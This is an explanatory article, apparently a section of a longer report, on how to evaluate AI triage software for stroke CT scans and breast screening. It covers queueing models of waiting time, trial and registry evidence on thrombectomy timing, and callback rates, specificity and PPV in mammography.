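| 80% | 89% | 1.7 min | 48 min | 11.0 min | 29 min |
| 100% | 0% | 40 min | – | 40 min | 0 min |

Losing 15 points of sensitivity adds more delay than losing 29 points of specificity. Near the starting point, one percentage point of sensitivity saves as much time as nearly four points of specificity. In 1,000 scans, lowering the threshold saves time for stroke patients as a group as long as it adds fewer than about 34 false alarms for each extra stroke flagged. This exchange rate comes from the queue, not from anyone's opinion about harms. It supports the usual advice to put sensitivity first in triage, except at the extreme in the last row, where the tool flags every scan.

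The model also shows that saving some time is a very low bar. With equal reading times, any tool that flags strokes more often than it flags other scans shortens the average wait for stroke patients. What a hospital needs to know is how many minutes it would save, and that depends mostly on the hospital. Here is the same tool with a less busy or busier radiologist:

| Share of time the radiologist is busy | Wait without the tool | Wait for strokes with it | Time saved |
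|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 min | 0.8 min | 3.4 min |
| 50% | 10 min | 1.6 min | 8.4 min |
| 80% | 40 min | 4.2 min | 36 min |
| 90% | 90 min | 7.6 min | 82 min |

The time a tool can save also depends on staffing. Two radiologists sharing twice as many scans would also be busy 80% of the time, but the wait without a tool would be only about 18 minutes, because a scan can go to whichever of them is free first. A tool could therefore save at most about 18 minutes. Thompson and colleagues conclude that triage software helps most in busy, short-staffed departments.

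Two of the model's assumptions favour the tool. The first is that radiologists interrupt the scan they are reading to open a flagged one, but they may prefer to finish it first. In that case, the standard formula for a queue without interruptions, which *Triage effectiveness* (2026) applies to emergency departments, gives stroke patients a mean wait of 11.4 minutes instead of 4.2, and the saving falls from 36 minutes to 29. The second assumption is that the software flags a scan the moment it arrives. If it takes four minutes to analyse the images, it no longer helps the department whose radiologist is busy 30% of the time, because most scans there would already have been opened.

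Other simplifications matter less than one might expect. Doctors sometimes phone to demand that a scan be read immediately, which delays all the others. Thompson and colleagues found that even if half of all scans were requested this way, the time saved would hardly change, because the requests lengthen the wait by about as much with the tool as without it.

The formula also gives a wait for each kind of clot. In the department that is busy 80% of the time, with the pooled sensitivities from the meta-analysis and the same 19.4% of scans flagged overall, the results would be:

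| Location of the clot | Sensitivity | Mean wait with the tool | Change from 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carotid or M1 | 92% | 6 min | 34 min shorter |
| M2 or M3 | 53% | 24 min | 16 min shorter |
| Back of the brain, if the tool finds none | 0% | 49 min | 9 min longer |

So a tool with an excellent average can still leave some stroke patients worse off than they would be with no tool.

### The patients who wait longer

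Reordering the list doesn't change how fast scans are read, so the average wait over all scans in the worked case stays at 40 minutes. Among 1,000 scans, the 100 stroke patients save about 3,600 minutes in total, and the other 900 patients lose the same amount, or about 4 minutes each. That is an excellent trade if the other 900 are well or can wait, but some of them may have a different emergency.

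Mastrianni and colleagues extended the model to cover this. In their first scenario, a tool checks the 30% of scans that are CT angiograms for LVOs, but not the remaining 70%, which are plain CT scans. Some of the plain scans show a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and its outer covering. One radiologist takes 30 minutes per scan and is busy 80% of the time, so the wait without a tool is 120 minutes. They found that the time saved for LVO patients rises steeply as the tool's threshold falls, peaks at a false-alarm share of about 20%, and then declines.

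A hospital that wanted to save as much time as possible for LVO patients would therefore accept about twice as many false alarms as the average cleared tool raises. But the haemorrhage patients would pay for it. Putting the three thresholds from the 1,000-angiogram example into the formulas above gives:

| False-alarm share | Sensitivity | Time saved per LVO patient | Extra wait per haemorrhage patient |
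|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 82% | 97 min | 5 min |
| 9% | 92% | 109 min | 7 min |
| 20% | 97% | 114 min | 12 min |

Going from 9% to 20% saves each LVO patient another 5 minutes and delays each haemorrhage patient by about 4. With the prevalences in the model, 1,000 scans include about 38 LVOs and 147 subdural haemorrhages, so the LVO patients would gain about 200 minutes in total and the haemorrhage patients would lose about 640. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if a minute matters at least three times as much to someone with an LVO. It may well matter more, but the doctors who treat both groups should make that judgement, and a curve that covers only LVO patients doesn't show that it is needed.

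One remedy is to add a second tool that looks for haemorrhages. In Mastrianni and colleagues' second scenario, this greatly shortens the wait for patients with a subdural haemorrhage and adds little to the wait for LVO patients. In the third scenario, some patients have a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed over the surface of the brain that neither tool is designed to find. Their scans wait behind two groups of flagged scans. With average tools, the formulas give these patients a wait about 24 minutes longer than with no software.

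Making the haemorrhage tool less specific would help patients with a subarachnoid bleed. The tool examines every plain CT scan, so some of its false alarms are for these patients, who then move up the list by accident. Each of these alerts counts as an error in a table of true and false positives.

A department with several tools must also decide which alerts to read first. It can put all flagged scans in one group and read them in order of arrival, or it can rank the conditions and read suspected LVOs before suspected haemorrhages. Ranking saves more time for LVO patients but makes the patients ranked below them wait longer. If all flagged scans share one group and the LVO tool's threshold is too strict, LVO patients can wait longer than they would without any software, because scans flagged for haemorrhage are read before the LVO scans the tool misses.

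These results come from a model, and nobody has yet checked its version with several tools against hospital records, but the underlying arithmetic is hard to dispute. The software is free in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, so a hospital can enter its own scan numbers, reading times and prevalences before buying a second or third tool.

### Waiting times in real hospitals

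Most measurements of actual waiting times come from studies of tools that look for bleeding in the brain or other urgent findings on CT. These measurements fit the model fairly well, including its prediction that many departments have little to gain.

*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021) measured how long head CT scans waited to be read at an academic hospital that used Aidoc's haemorrhage tool. For outpatients, the median wait was 35 minutes if the tool flagged the scan and 326 minutes if it did not. For emergency patients, the medians were 14 and 16 minutes, and the difference was not statistically significant. Radiologists were already reading emergency scans quickly, so moving a flagged scan to the front of the list changed little. The tool made the biggest difference for outpatients, whose scans nobody had thought were urgent. Only 39 outpatient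 scans were flagged, but someone with an unsuspected brain haemorrhage who would otherwise wait more than five hours has a lot to gain from an early reading.

However, comparing flagged with unflagged scans overstates the benefit. In the worked case above, flagged scans wait 1.8 minutes and unflagged ones 49, a gap of 47 minutes, but the tool saves stroke patients only 36. Part of the gap exists because the tool makes unflagged scans wait longer, and part because the comparison leaves out the strokes the tool missed. In a real hospital, flagged patients may also be visibly sicker, so doctors would have chased their results anyway. A fairer study compares all patients who turned out to have the condition, flagged or not, before and after the hospital installed the tool. Researchers should also check that the number of scans and radiologists stayed about the same, since a change in either can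 affect waiting times more than the tool does.

Even then, an average over the whole week can hide the effect. To explain why earlier studies of triage software disagreed, FDA and University of Chicago researchers analysed working hours and off-hours separately. The device they studied shortened the time to a report only during working hours, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage software significantly reduces radiology report turnaround times, with a caveat*. Shorter queues at night would explain this, as would a different way of sharing out the work. A hospital that mainly wants help at night shouldn't rely on a daytime result.

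A study should report both the mean and the median wait, along with the share of patients who waited longer than the stroke team considers safe. Among the emergency patients above, the median wait for an unflagged scan was 16 minutes but the mean was 85, because a few scans waited for hours. A tool could shorten those long waits without changing the median.

Some studies report time saved without measuring how long patients wait. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) found that software finished interpreting emergency brain scans about 59 minutes sooner than radiologists did, and described the difference as clinically important. But the patient does not benefit from those 59 minutes if the radiologist still opens the scan at the usual time.

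### A phone alert needs a different clock

Reordering a radiologist's list and alerting a specialist by phone save time at different steps. For a reordered list, a study should measure the time from when the scan joins the list to when a radiologist opens it. An alert doesn't change the list, so the radiologist opens the scan no sooner. A study that timed radiologists' reports would therefore show no benefit from the alert, even if the specialist had seen the clot half an hour earlier.

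For an alert, timing should start when the scan is complete and stop when the specialist looks at the images. The time saved is the difference between this interval and the time the specialist would otherwise have taken to hear about the patient. In the busy department, a scan waits 40 minutes and takes 10 to read, so a radiologist who phones immediately afterwards reaches the specialist after 50 minutes. Suppose the software analyses the scan in 5 minutes and the specialist opens the alert 3 minutes later. That saves 42 minutes for each flagged stroke. The alert doesn't change the timing for missed strokes, so at a sensitivity of 95%, the average saving over all strokes is 0.95 × 42, or about 40 minutes.

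In the department whose radiologist is busy 30% of the time, the usual call would come after about 14 minutes, and the same alert would save only 6 minutes on average. If the front-line doctor phones the specialist while the patient is still in the scanner, the alert may save no time.

False alarms no longer hold up other scans, so they don't appear in this calculation, but frequent ones can still delay stroke patients' care by making the specialist slower to open alerts. If she opens them after 15 minutes instead of 3, the average saving in the busy department falls from 40 minutes to 29. In the quiet department it disappears, because the radiologist's call now comes first. The limit of 34 false alarms per extra stroke was for the reading list, and can't be used to estimate how many a specialist on call will tolerate. To find that out, a hospital has to record when each alert arrives and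 when the specialist opens it, and see whether the gap grows.

If a product both alerts the specialist and gets the radiologist to the scan sooner, the time saved by each needs to be measured, but the two savings can't simply be added. If the specialist has already seen the clot on her phone, the radiologist reaching the scan 36 minutes early may no longer matter.

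## Whether faster stroke alerts lead to faster treatment and better recovery

An early alert helps a stroke patient only if it leads to earlier clot removal and earlier removal leaves the patient less disabled. After the alert, a specialist has to look at the images and decide to treat, and the patient may then need a transfer. At the treating hospital, a team gathers and a doctor punctures an artery, usually in the groin, to begin removing the clot (thrombectomy). If the procedure works, blood flows through the blocked vessel again (reperfusion). About 90 days later, a clinician scores the patient's disability on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Researchers usually count a score of 0 to 2 as functional independence.

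Each common measure covers only part of this chain:

| Measure | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the software, or of clinicians using it | Reading the scan | Whether anyone acts sooner |
| Time from scan to specialist's view | The alert and the response to it | Waits for an ambulance, a team or a room |
| Door-in-door-out time | Arrival at the first hospital to departure for the second | The journey and any delay at the second hospital |
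| Door-to-groin time | Arrival at the treating hospital to the start of thrombectomy | Patients who never have the procedure |
| Door-to-reperfusion time | Arrival to restored blood flow | The same patients, and those whose vessel stays blocked |
| Thrombectomy rate | How many patients have the procedure | Whether it came in time to help |
| Rankin score at 90 days | Recovery | Which step made the difference |

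*Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, for example, belongs in the first row. Twenty-one NHS clinicians read 20 scans, half of them with Brainomix's software, and detected LVOs faster and more accurately with it. No patient's treatment depended on these readings, so the experiment couldn't show whether treatment would have started earlier.

Time saved at one step can be lost at the next. Suppose an alert reaches the specialist 20 minutes earlier at night, when the thrombectomy team needs 45 minutes to come in from home. If she calls the team immediately, the procedure can start 20 minutes earlier. But if another patient occupies the only suitable room for the next 90 minutes, the earlier alert doesn't change when the procedure starts.

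### What a delay costs

The best-known estimate of how delay affects recovery comes from five randomised trials of thrombectomy. Saver, Goyal and colleagues, in *Time to Treatment With Endovascular Thrombectomy and Outcomes From Ischemic Stroke* (2016), pooled the records of all 1,287 patients and analysed in detail 390 whose vessel the procedure had largely reopened. In their model, 64% of patients were independent at three months if blood flow returned three hours after the first symptoms, but only 46% if it took eight hours. Each hour of delay lowered the share of independent patients by 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 8.3).

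Delay inside the hospital seemed to do about twice as much harm. Saver and colleagues estimated that, for every 1,000 patients who came straight to the treating hospital, shortening the time from arrival to reperfusion by 15 minutes would leave 39 with less disability, including 25 more who were independent. At the hourly rate above, saving 15 minutes would make only 13 more independent.

They suggest several reasons for the gap. Hospitals record arrival times accurately but often have to guess when a stroke began, which obscures the relationship between time since onset and outcome. The trials also selected patients after arrival, so they left out people whose brain tissue had died quickly on the way. In addition, door-to-reperfusion time includes the procedure itself, and a clot that is hard to remove can both prolong the procedure and lead to a worse recovery. An alert can't make a clot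 easier to remove, so the higher figure may overstate what an alert can achieve.

Jahan, Saver and colleagues, in *Association Between Time to Treatment With Endovascular Reperfusion Therapy and Outcomes* (2019), checked the relationship in ordinary practice, using a US registry of 6,756 patients at 231 hospitals. They stopped the clock at groin puncture, which avoids the problem of stubborn clots. The two studies give these rates:

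| Study | Interval | Gain per 100 patients for each 15 minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Saver and colleagues | First symptoms to reperfusion | 1.3 more independent at 90 days |
| Saver and colleagues | Arrival to reperfusion | 2.5 more independent at 90 days |
| Jahan and colleagues | First symptoms to groin puncture, within 4.5 hours | 0.9 more independent at discharge |
| Jahan and colleagues | Arrival to groin puncture, within 2 hours | 2.1 more discharged home; 1.5 fewer deaths or discharges to hospice |

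Neither study assigned patients to wait. Hospitals may take longer to treat patients who are confused, unstable or hard to diagnose, and these patients might do worse even with prompt treatment. Jahan and colleagues adjusted for 28 characteristics of the patients and 9 of the hospitals, which reduces the problem but can't remove it. They also lacked the 90-day score for 44% of patients, so the registry rates in the table use outcomes at discharge.

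Each hour of delay may have a smaller effect in patients unlike those in the trials. Qiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy*, followed 288 patients at one Chinese hospital. Each extra hour before groin puncture raised the odds of a worse 90-day score by 8% (2% to 14%), compared with about 14% in the pooled trials. More than half of the patients at this hospital already had a large area of dead brain tissue, and most of the trials excluded such patients.

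Studies of changes to how hospitals work give better evidence that speed itself helps. Some hospitals take patients directly to the thrombectomy room, skipping the usual stops. *Strategies to reduce delays in delivering mechanical thrombectomy for acute ischaemic stroke* describes a meta-analysis of seven studies of this approach, some randomised and some not, with 1,971 patients. Going directly cut door-to-groin time by 31 minutes (18 to 44) and made functional independence 25% more likely (2% to 53%). The gain in independence is at least as large as the rates in the table would predict, although its interval includes almost no gain.

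These rates are averages over patients whose brain tissue dies at very different speeds. In some people, small neighbouring arteries keep the threatened tissue alive for many hours. *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions* summarises two trials, DAWN and DEFUSE 3, that used brain imaging to find such patients. In DAWN, which treated people 6 to 24 hours after they were last known to be well, 49% of those who had thrombectomy regained independence, compared with 13% of those who didn't. *In selected patients with anterior-circulation large-vessel stroke* (Shannon, 2026) reports a Chinese trial in which even later treatment improved function but also increased bleeding and deaths. Ten minutes probably matter much less for a patient who still has tissue to save after 20 hours than for one who arrives after an hour. Jahan and colleagues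 likewise found that outcomes worsened more steeply with delay in the first four and a half hours than later.

### The Houston trial

The strongest study of LVO alerts is a randomised trial at four hospitals in the Houston area. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the hospitals started without the software and switched it on one at a time. At most points in the trial, some hospitals had the software and others didn't, so the researchers could separate its effect from general improvement over time. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because its many trainees needed more preparation.

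The Viz.ai software took less than five minutes on average to process a scan, and its phone app let the team view the images and message each other. The trial included 243 patients who came through the emergency department and had thrombectomy, 140 before the switch and 103 after it. Door-to-groin time fell by 11.2 minutes (4.2 to 18.2) from a median of about 100. Nearly all of the reduction came after the CT scan began, which is when an alert should help.

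Because the trial included only four hospitals, it is hard to be sure how much of the time saved was due to the software. When Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues also adjusted for the month of the trial, the estimate barely changed, but the interval widened to between half a minute and 22 minutes. Staff may also have worked faster because they knew colleagues could see the alerts and messages. The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show whether the automatic detection or the group messaging saved the time.

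At the rates from the pooled trials, saving 11 minutes should make between one and two more patients in every 100 independent. The trial was far too small to detect that. At 90 days, 32% of patients were independent before the switch and 42% after it, but the adjusted odds ratio was 1.3, with an interval from 0.42 to 4.0, so the result is compatible with a large harm or an even larger benefit. Detecting a rise from 32% to 34% would take nearly 9,000 patients in each group by the usual standards, and more if researchers randomised whole hospitals.

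Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a suspiciously large drop. At the rate Jahan and colleagues found, saving 11 minutes would lower deaths and hospice discharges by about one percentage point, so the time saved can't explain the drop. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation but noted that fewer patients after the switch had clots in the internal carotid artery, which are more dangerous, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Still, if the later patients were less ill, they may also have been easier to treat quickly.

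### The English hospitals

The Houston researchers excluded patients transferred from other hospitals, who might gain the most time from an alert. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (2025), by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, included these patients. It compared 26 hospitals that installed Brainomix's software with 81 others, using national records of 452,952 stroke patients. Four of the researchers worked for Brainomix, but the company did not carry out the analysis.

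Between 2019 and 2022, the share of stroke patients who had thrombectomy doubled from 2.3% to 4.6% at the 26 evaluation hospitals and rose from 1.6% to 2.6% elsewhere. The odds of having thrombectomy rose by a factor 1.24 times as large at the evaluation hospitals as elsewhere (1.08 to 1.43). If their rate had risen by the same proportion as elsewhere, it would have reached about 3.7%, so on this comparison the software accounts for at most about 0.9 of the 2.3-percentage-point increase.

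Even that figure could be too high or too low. The 26 hospitals were not assigned at random, and joining an evaluation may have led them to improve other parts of their stroke care. On the other hand, 69% of the comparison hospitals were also using AI software by the end, which would hide some of its effect.

Nagaratnam and colleagues also compared patients within the 26 hospitals after installation, when doctors used the software for only 54% of them. The patients for whom doctors used it had higher odds of thrombectomy, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.57 (1.33 to 1.86). Reweighting the two groups to make them more alike reduced the ratio to 1.29 (1.05 to 1.58). Among transferred patients who had thrombectomy, the median door-in-door-out time was 128 minutes with the software and 192 without it.

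This comparison is much weaker, because doctors may have used the software mainly when they already suspected a treatable stroke. At some hospitals, someone may have had to send the scan to it by hand. The figures for clot-dissolving drugs suggest that this selection was strong. Patients whose scans went through the software were about twice as likely to receive the drugs (17.7% against 9.0%), but the hospitals' overall rate fell from 15.0% to 13.2% when they installed it, much as it did elsewhere. The overall rate should have risen if the software had caused the difference between the two groups. The 64-minute gap in transfer times may also reflect selection, since when staff recognise a stroke late, the patient is likely to leave late and may never have a scan sent to the software.

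NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reported that patients were getting treatment "more than an hour earlier" because of the tool. The hour is the difference in departure times from the first hospital among 747 transferred patients. It excludes the journey and the wait at the second hospital, and it comes from the comparison most open to selection bias.

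Patients whose scans went through the software were slightly more likely to be independent at discharge (47.1%, compared with 45.6% of other patients). The in-hospital death rate was 10.5% in both groups. Six-month scores were available for fewer than a quarter of patients, so the evaluation can't show whether the difference lasted.

The software may help more by increasing the number of thrombectomies than by speeding them up. In the pooled trials, thrombectomy raised a patient's chance of independence by 18 to 24 percentage points if it started three to six hours after the first symptoms. If the software really led to nine more thrombectomies per 1,000 stroke patients, and those patients benefited as much as trial patients did, about two more people per 1,000 would regain independence. Saving 11 minutes for each of the 46 patients per 1,000 who had the procedure would help fewer than one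 more person per 1,000 regain independence. A study that measures only how quickly treated patients get thrombectomy would miss the larger benefit.

### Before-and-after studies, and the null result at Northwell

Most other evidence comes from hospitals that compared their patients before and after installing the software. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a review, describes one such study of 262 thrombectomy patients, in which door-to-groin time fell by 15 minutes and transfer time by 37. Another review, *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)*, cites a study of 115 patients whose median door-in-door-out time fell by 77 to 106 minutes. Reductions this large are possible where the old process was slow, but before-and-after comparisons make it hard to know what caused them.

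Hospitals are always trying to treat strokes faster, partly because US accreditation depends on it. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, compared 84 patients from the two years before installation with 138 from the two years after, and reported faster treatment. The midpoints of those periods are two years apart, so a hospital that was already getting half a minute faster every month would show a 12-minute reduction in treatment time even without the software, about as much as the Houston trial found. Outside events can also distort these comparisons. Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-based decision support software*, studied a British hospital that switched on its software on 1 March 2020, just as the Covid-19 pandemic was reaching Britain.

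The mix of patients also changed after the late-window trials, when doctors began to offer thrombectomy to people they would previously have turned away. Some of these patients need extra imaging and longer discussion, so average treatment times can rise even while the hospital gets faster at treating similar patients. The number of thrombectomies also rises, whether or not the hospital uses alert software.

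Average door-to-groin times can also mislead because hospitals can record them only for patients who have the procedure. Suppose ten patients with an LVO arrive before a hospital installs the software. Staff treat eight of them after 90 minutes on average and overlook the other two. After installation, ten similar patients arrive. Staff treat eight of them after 80 minutes on average and the other two, whom they would have overlooked without the software, after 150 minutes. All ten are better off, but the average time has risen from 90 minutes to 94. The average can also fall when care gets worse, if the patients who wait longest become too ill to treat and are no longer counted. A hospital should therefore report how many patients had an LVO and how many of them it treated, alongside the times.

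All of this also applies to studies that find no benefit. *AI Tools Show Limited Impact on Stroke Outcomes at Already-Optimized Centers* (Mann, 2026) reports a study that Maria Sanmartin and colleagues presented in December at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. They compared two groups of stroke patients at a high-volume Northwell Health centre in New York: 205 treated between 2014 and 2018, and 671 treated between 2021 and 2024, after the centre had adopted several AI tools. They found no significant difference in the times from imaging to treatment or in where patients went on discharge.

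Sanmartin attributes the result to Northwell's heavy earlier investment in its stroke workflow, which left little time to save. She expects more benefit at hospitals with slower processes or fewer specialists. This is plausible because it fits the queueing predictions and the English evaluation, in which the odds ratio for thrombectomy was 2.34 at hospitals that mostly couldn't perform it and 1.28 at the specialist centres, although selection affects both figures. However, she offered the explanation after the result was known. To test it, researchers would need to show how long scans at Northwell used to wait before a specialist saw them, and whether hospitals with longer waits gained more.

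The finding on discharge is very weak evidence, because 876 patients are far too few to detect a gain of one or two in every 100. The finding on times is more informative. If most of the patients had a recorded treatment time, and those times varied about as much as Houston's, the study should have detected a saving of 11 minutes. However, the earlier period began before the first successful thrombectomy trial appeared in December 2014, and the later one came after doctors had started treating patients up to 24 hours after a stroke. The more complicated cases in the later period could have hidden a real saving.

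### When minutes can stand in for recovery

For patients who arrive at a thrombectomy centre within a few hours of their first symptoms, and who would have had the procedure anyway, door-to-groin time is a good enough substitute for measuring recovery. Earlier treatment was associated with better recovery in both the pooled trials and the registry, and the studies of direct transfer to the procedure room suggest that cutting the delay causes some of the improvement. No single hospital will treat enough patients to measure the effect of 11 minutes on disability. A hospital can measure the time saved, estimate the gain using the lower rate of 1.3 more independent patients per 100 for each 15 minutes, and check that the share of vessels reopened and the rate of bleeding haven't got worse.

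A hospital can't justify this calculation by measuring only the time until the alert or until the specialist opens the images. It first has to show that the procedure started earlier. Door-in-door-out time, which runs from a patient's arrival at the first hospital to their departure for the second, is a closer measure. But a transferred patient can still lose the saved minutes at the second hospital, so the two hospitals need to link their records and measure the whole interval from first arrival to the start of the procedure.

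Time saved is a poor substitute for recovery as a measure when the software changes who gets treated, as it may at small hospitals without specialists and in remote places. In these settings, the main measure should be the share of all LVO patients who have thrombectomy, followed by their 90-day scores. The University of Cincinnati's *How artificial intelligence is offering new hope for stroke patients in Alaska* describes clinicians who use AI to analyse scans while patients travel, sometimes for several hours, to one of the state's five clot-removal specialists. An early result could save a lot of time, but it could also determine whether a patient makes the journey at all.

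Researchers could test the effect on recovery directly by randomising whole networks of hospitals, just as screening researchers can follow deaths as well as interval cancers. Trials of the necessary size are possible in stroke care. *Infarct volume versus NIHSS score for ischemic and bleeding risk stratification* uses data on 14,949 patients from GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a Chinese trial. That trial randomised groups of patients to test a different kind of stroke software, which supports clinical decisions. A trial of LVO alerts would need even more hospitals than GOLDEN BRIDGE II, because only a small share of stroke patients have thrombectomy.

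## Measuring a breast screening tool: specificity and callback rate

About one in eight of the angiograms in the stroke example showed a large vessel occlusion (LVO), but fewer than one in a hundred women screened for breast cancer has it. Nearly everyone a breast screening tool could call back is therefore healthy, so specificity determines most of the work the tool creates. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how many cancers the tool finds.

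### What low prevalence does to the counts

The earlier example of 10,000 women with 67 cancers is realistic. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, the Swedish trial. In the group whose mammograms two radiologists read without AI, sensitivity was 73.8%, specificity was 98.5%, and there were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. That is about 18 missed cancers in 10,000 women. If these are the 26.2% of cancers that the readers missed, there were 67 cancers in total. The readers find about 50 of them and call back 149 women without cancer.

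Now suppose that the programme's decisions had the error rates of the average stroke tool, with a sensitivity of 92.4% and a specificity of 91.4%:

| Per 10,000 women | Two Swedish readers | Stroke tool's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 50 | 62 |
| Cancers missed | 17 | 5 |
| False callbacks | 149 | 854 |
| Callback rate | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| PPV | 25% | 7% |

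The programme would find 12 more cancers but add 705 false callbacks, or about 59 for each extra cancer. The clinic would have to assess more than four times as many women. Among the angiograms, the same two error rates gave a PPV of 61%.

A one-point change in specificity changes the result for 99 women here, compared with less than one woman for a one-point change in sensitivity. A tool that found every cancer would add only 17 callbacks to the Swedish readers' total if its specificity were the same as theirs. The callback rate is therefore nearly the same as the false-alarm share, and a drop in specificity that looks trivial in a table of results can produce more callbacks than a clinic can handle.

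Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level* reports that England's breast screening programme called back 68,664 women in 2023/24 and found cancer in 16,677, so about 52,000 of the callbacks were false. The growth in screening that NHS England has reported since then implies that about 1.95 million women had a mammogram that year. If specificity had been one percentage point lower, there would have been about 19,000 more false callbacks.

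### Why the callback rate needs the detection rate beside it

Three of the measures in the table are linked by a simple formula:

callback rate × PPV = cancer detection rate.

In England in 2023/24, the callback rate was about 3.5% and the PPV 24%, so the detection rate was about 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women. Anyone who knows two of these measures can work out the third. None of them includes the cancers the readers missed.

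A callback rate is hard to interpret without the detection rate because it includes women with and without cancer. A programme could match the Swedish readers' 2.0% by calling back 199 women at random, but it would find only one or two cancers. If the callback rate falls after a hospital installs new software, the readers may be calling back fewer healthy women or missing more cancers. The first explanation is more likely if the detection rate has held steady.

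A high PPV can also be a sign that readers are missing cancers. If the Swedish readers called back only the 40 women with the most suspicious mammograms and 30 of them had cancer, the PPV would be 75%, but the readers would have missed more than half of the cancers. *Breast screening supporting information*, the English programme's guidance on its standards, tells screening services to look at PPV alongside interval cancers, because a very high PPV may mean that a service calls back only women with obvious cancers.

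The detection rate depends on who comes for screening and how often. A programme that screens older women, or waits longer between rounds, finds more cancers per 1,000 mammograms even if its readers are no better. So comparing a tool's detection rate with that of human readers is fair only if both read mammograms from similar women.

### US and European benchmarks

The best US figures come from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a group of registries that link mammography records to cancer diagnoses. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) uses the consortium's data to measure how well radiologists read 458,175 tomosynthesis (3D mammography) screening examinations. It also lists the ranges that US experts consider acceptable. The English figures below are for 2023/24, and the English specificity is an estimate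 from the counts above.

| Measure | US, 3D mammography, 2011–2018 | Acceptable range in the US | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback rate | 8.3% | 5–12% | 3.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 5.8 | 2.5 or more | 8.6 |
| PPV of a callback | 6.9% | 3–8% | 24% |
| Specificity | 92.2% | 88–95% | about 97% |
| Sensitivity, with one year's follow-up | 87.4% | above 75% | – |

The figures in the US column are close to those for the programme with the stroke tool's error rates. A callback rate of 9.2% and a PPV of 7% would be alarming in Sweden but normal in the United States.

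England's limits are much tighter than the US range. According to *Breast screening supporting information*, a service should call back fewer than 9% of women at their first screen and fewer than 4%, ideally fewer than 3%, at later ones. The limit is higher for first screens because the readers have no earlier mammogram for comparison. Elsewhere in Europe, organised programmes generally aim for between 3% and 7%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a 2025 review. In Ireland, the callback rate between 2000 and 2019 rose from about 5.5% to 10% at first screens, but only from about 2.3% to 3% at later ones.

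The same review states that about 0.5% of women called back in the United States turn out to have cancer. The true figure is at least ten times higher. Screening finds cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women, or 0.5%, so the review probably divided by the number of women screened instead of the number called back.

The age of the women screened explains only a small part of why US radiologists call back more women than radiologists in England do. American women often start screening in their forties, when mammograms are harder to read. In US records from 2003 to 2009, radiologists using detection software called back about 8% of cancer-free women aged 50 to 73, compared with 11% of those in their forties. In England, the share is under 3% among women mostly aged 50 to 70.

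More frequent screening lowers the US PPV because fewer new cancers have had time to appear since the last mammogram, but it can't explain the whole difference from England. If US radiologists found as many cancers per 1,000 women as English radiologists do, and still called back 8.3%, their PPV would be only about 10%.

How programmes decide on callbacks probably matters more. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, note that European guidelines call for double reading, as in England and Sweden. A second radiologist can therefore question a doubtful callback before anyone contacts the woman. In the United States, one radiologist usually decides alone, and fear of being sued over a missed cancer may make them more cautious. The targets also differ. A US radiologist who calls back 10% of women is within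 the acceptable range and has little reason to lower that rate.

The two Swedish readers would fail the US standard because their callback rate is below its minimum and their specificity and PPV are above its maximums. The minimum callback rate exists because a radiologist who calls back very few women may be missing cancers, but this should be checked by looking at the cancers found and missed. A quarter of the US radiologists had a PPV above 9.3%, which also puts them outside the acceptable range, even though a higher PPV means that their callbacks were right more often. Onega and colleagues think that the ranges are probably out of date. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, updated in 2026 with data up to 2021, still uses them and reports that 71.5% of radiologists reading 3D mammograms fall within the callback range.

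The US ranges come from expert opinion, and England set its current limits from the spread of results its own services achieved between 2016 and 2019. Neither country derived its limits from the harms of missed cancers and false callbacks. A tool that meets the limits performs about as well as local radiologists, but the limits can't show whether those radiologists are calling back the right number of women.

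### What a false callback costs

Counts from Onega and colleagues show that most false callbacks end after further images, without a biopsy. Radiologists called back 83 of every 1,000 women who had a 3D mammogram, and about 78 of those callbacks were false. About 14 of the 83 women had a biopsy, which found cancer in 5, so about 9 of the 78 false callbacks led to a biopsy.

The risk also builds up over repeated screens. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives these chances of at least one false callback over ten years in the United States:

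| Screening interval | 2D mammography | 3D mammography |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 56% | 50% |
| Every two years | 38% | 36% |

These figures are close to what a simple calculation gives. If screens are independent and specificity is s, the chance of at least one false callback in n screens is 1 − sⁿ. Over five screens, that chance is 36% at the stroke tool's specificity of 91.4% and 7% at the Swedish readers' 98.5%. Real screens aren't fully independent, since a woman whose mammograms are hard to read may be called back repeatedly, but the gap between 36% and 7% is too large for that to matter much.

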